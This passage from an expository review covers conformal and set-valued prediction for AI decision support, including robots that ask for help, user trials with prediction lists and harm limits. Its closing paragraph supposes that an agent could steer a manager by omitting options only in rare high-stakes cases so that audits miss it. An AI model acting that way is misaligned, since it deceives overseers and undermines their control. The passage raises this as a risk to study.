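| Score | Points for a correct pair | Better answer |
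|---|---|---|
| Discounted accuracy | 0.5 | One label |
| Utility with 0.65 for a pair | 0.65 | One label |
| F-measure with β = 1 | 0.67 | One label |
| Utility with 0.8 for a pair | 0.8 | Both labels |
| Recall | 1 | Both labels |

When there are only two labels, naming both is a safe option with a fixed payoff, like Wait. The size of that payoff determines how likely a label must be before it is worth naming alone. Once the score is fixed, the best list is easy to compute. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) reports that this takes about K log K steps for K labels under one popular family of scores. But a list that maximises a score need not reach any particular coverage, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) warns that such a list means something different from one built to reach a set coverage.

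In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) designed a method for finding out how much vagueness a particular user will accept, because they knew of no practical one. The user sees a few cases with the answers of two classifiers, one that always gives a single label and one that sometimes gives several, and says which classifier they prefer. Suppose the first is right 80% of the time, while the second gives only the right label 65% of the time and a pair that includes it another 20%. The two classifiers tie if a correct pair is worth 0.75 of a correct single label, so a user who prefers the second values a pair at more than that. Each answer roughly halves the range of values the user might place on a pair.

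The procedure found the right value on all six datasets, using 4 to 12 cases per question and 32 to 42 over five questions. But the user was simulated with a fixed preference, and real people may be less consistent. The score also depends only on the length of a correct list, so missing a cancer scores the same as missing a cold. Lopes de Souza and colleagues acknowledge that caution about catastrophic errors would require more than this one number. Still, judging a few concrete cases is probably easier for most people than naming a pessimism weight.

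### Robots and agents that ask for help

A robot can also use a set of options to decide when to ask for help. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an early example, the 2023 system KnowNo, in which a language model plans for a robot. KnowNo scores the candidate actions and keeps those that pass a calibrated threshold. If more than one passes, the robot stops and asks a person.

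A calibrated list can lead a system to ask a question even when the same action is best under every admitted weight. If merging has a 40% chance of being a mistake, a system with 90% coverage would probably list both readings and therefore ask. But it would be just as likely to ask about a test copy as about the live database, because its threshold does not depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

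In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the user sets an error budget, the highest acceptable chance that the list of actions omits the correct one. Users also supply the calibration answers. The scoring penalises a list that leaves out any suitable action, which discourages guessing at an intention the user did not state.

The calibration formula sets the threshold at the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the lowest, where N is the number of cases and ε is the allowed error rate. An error rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 cases, 1% requires 99, and 0.1% requires 999. With fewer cases, that position is past the end of the list of scores, and the only safe set is the one that contains every action.

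*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a robot's language model to lower its help rate, the share of time steps at which it needs a person. It reports substantially lower help rates than other fine-tuning methods. Benavoli and colleagues warned against penalising a machine for asking, but the danger is smaller here because the system still applies a calibrated threshold after fine-tuning. The model can lower the help rate by becoming more accurate, but overconfidence alone should not lower coverage.

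The same method can serve agents that do research. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) tests a model on ten types of decision that scientific agents face, including which direction to take and whether the user needs to confirm something. With a target coverage of 95%, a version that used the state of the research gave shorter lists than one that used only the question, at similar overall coverage. The shorter lists were justified because the extra context made the answers clearer. The test had only 50 cases of each type, so the measured coverage for any one type could easily be off by six percentage points.

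Coverage at each step does not guarantee the same coverage over a whole task. If each list has a 95% chance of containing the right action and misses are independent, the chance that all ten lists in a ten-step task contain it is about 60%. To reach 95% for the whole task, each step would need about 99.5%. According to the survey, exchangeability is also less plausible when an agent acts repeatedly. A robot that puts a cup in the wrong place may later face situations that its calibration cases did not include.

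### Whether people decide better with a list

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 people. The three tasks were to recognise objects shown for 0.22 seconds, identify emotions in Reddit comments, and classify names in sentences from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three likeliest answers, and 50 saw conformal lists with about the same coverage as those three-answer lists. People who saw a list could still choose an answer that was not on it.

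People were more accurate with conformal lists than with lists of three in all three tasks. On the emotion task, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with lists of three. The conformal lists averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and their length also indicated how hard each case was for the model. When Cresswell and colleagues used longer conformal lists for the emotion task, averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The lists did not consistently make people faster.

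The trial had no group that saw only the model's best answer, so it can't establish that a list is better than a single recommendation. The model alone was more accurate than people with lists on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, it scored 67.2%, eight points higher than people with lists.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compared single answers with lists. Its 600 participants, in four equal groups, each labeled 16 images, 12 of them distorted, from 1,000 possible labels. Average accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the model's best answer, 64% with its ten best answers and 66% with conformal lists. The results differed widely between kinds of image.

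| Distorted images | No help | Best answer only | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | – | 89.6% | 79.5% |
| Hard, about 30 labels listed | 23.6% | 16.9% | 45.1% |
| Hard, about 91 labels listed | 52.2% | 40.9% | 51.1% |

People did better with a single answer when the model was usually right, and with a list when it was usually wrong. But the longest lists were no better than no help. People also overlooked correct answers. When someone with a conformal list mislabeled an undistorted image, the right label was on the list 60% of the time. High coverage is therefore of limited use if people have to search dozens of options.

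A list can also help some groups more than others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reached this conclusion from experiments with 600 people on three tasks, comparing several kinds of list with no help. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* still found no clear account of how conformal lists affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

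### Holding people to the list

Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people should be free to choose a label outside the list. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about noisy images with 16 possible labels. People were right 76% of the time on their own, and the classifier was right about 85% of the time. People who had to choose from the list did better than those who could also choose "other", across the whole range of competitive settings.

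This result gives some support for letting a machine narrow people's options, but doing so also causes some mistakes. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) counts as harm the cases in which a person would have been right alone but the list excludes the right answer. If lists correct ten mistakes and cause two in 100 cases, accuracy rises by eight percentage points, but the harm is 2%. In the experiments, every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and a harm limit of 1% ruled out the settings that gave the best accuracy.

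Set-valued policies apply the same idea to sequences of actions. In medicine, such a policy would list every treatment whose predicted result is close to the best, and the clinician would choose among them using information the system lacks, such as a conversation with the patient. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this in a game in which 1,600 people fought simulated wildfires. At each step, the player chose which burning tile to put out. The system scored the tiles from 0 to 1, raised every score except the best by a small random amount, and offered only the tiles whose scores were then within a tolerance of the best tile's score.

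At the best tolerance, about 0.1, players did about 30% better than people without the system and 2.3% better than the AI alone. The second comparison is more impressive because the AI was much better than unaided people. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that a real fire would involve many things that a ten-by-ten grid leaves out.

Unlike E-admissibility, a tolerance can keep an action that is second best under every hypothesis, and its result may depend on the worst action available. At w = 0.5, Merge and Split are worth 0 and Wait is worth −1. If the system rescales each menu's values to run from 0 to 1, Wait scores 0, and a tolerance of 0.1 excludes it. Adding Purge, which is worth −494.5, raises Wait's score to 0.998, so the same tolerance keeps it.

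In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), people decided faster and more accurately, but felt less autonomous, when the AI left them one action than when it left two, four or six. With one action available, the person adds nothing to the decision, so the accuracy is the AI's. This is a reason to automate the task if the AI is reliable, but not evidence that the person is a useful check on the AI.

Evidence from clinicians is more limited. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), raters diagnosed 100 cases before and after seeing the response of AMIE, a medical AI system. Working separately, AMIE and the raters were about equally accurate, at 83.0% and 83.7% for the first diagnosis. After seeing AMIE's response, the raters ranked the correct diagnosis higher, and their agreement on the first diagnosis rose from 66% to 77%. The study did not randomise who got help, so part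 of the improvement could come from considering each case twice. The higher agreement is not necessarily an improvement, because all the raters had seen the same advice.

### Where the settings came from

Each of these systems has at least one number that someone had to set, and the studies differ in how much they relied on data to set it.

| Study | Setting | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
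| Cresswell and colleagues | Coverage of about 92%, 94% or 98% | Matched to lists of three on calibration data |
| *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* | Coverage of 95% | The designers' choice |
| Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez | Coverage | Accuracy of people using the lists |
| Straitouri and colleagues | Tolerance | Results of people playing the game |
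| *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* | Harm limit, such as 1% or 5% | The user's choice |
| *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* | Error budget | The user's choice |
| Lopes de Souza and colleagues | Points for a correct pair | The user's answers about sample cases |

The image-labelling study by Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez and the wildfire game come closest to using data alone to choose a setting. Both tested different settings on people and looked for the one with the best average result. This works without a pessimism weight because there is an agreed measure of success and a large supply of similar cases, whose frequencies can be used in place of the unknown probabilities. A company could tune its assistant's lists in the same way if it had thousands of past requests and knew afterwards what each customer database should have looked like.

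Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a list tuned to maximize it might omit the one option that would have prevented a disaster. The harm limit has the same weakness because it treats all wrong answers as equally harmful.

### Tasks without an answer key

These experiments were possible because each image had a correct label and each game ended with a number of surviving trees. An agent with open-ended aims often has no such measure. For example, if a company has never decided how much household records matter compared with individual ones, there is no correct answer for a list to contain, so coverage has no clear meaning. E-admissibility and maximality still apply in such cases.

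The experiments also started from a fixed list of options, such as 16 labels or the tiles that were on fire. An agent that invents its own plans can propose an action unlike anything in its calibration data. Even for a familiar kind of action, a few hundred calibration examples would rarely include a disaster that happens once in ten thousand cases.

The classifiers in these trials also had no objective that depended on which label people chose. An agent pursuing its own objective could steer a manager by leaving options off the list. It might do this only in rare, high-stakes situations, so good coverage on routine requests would not rule it out.
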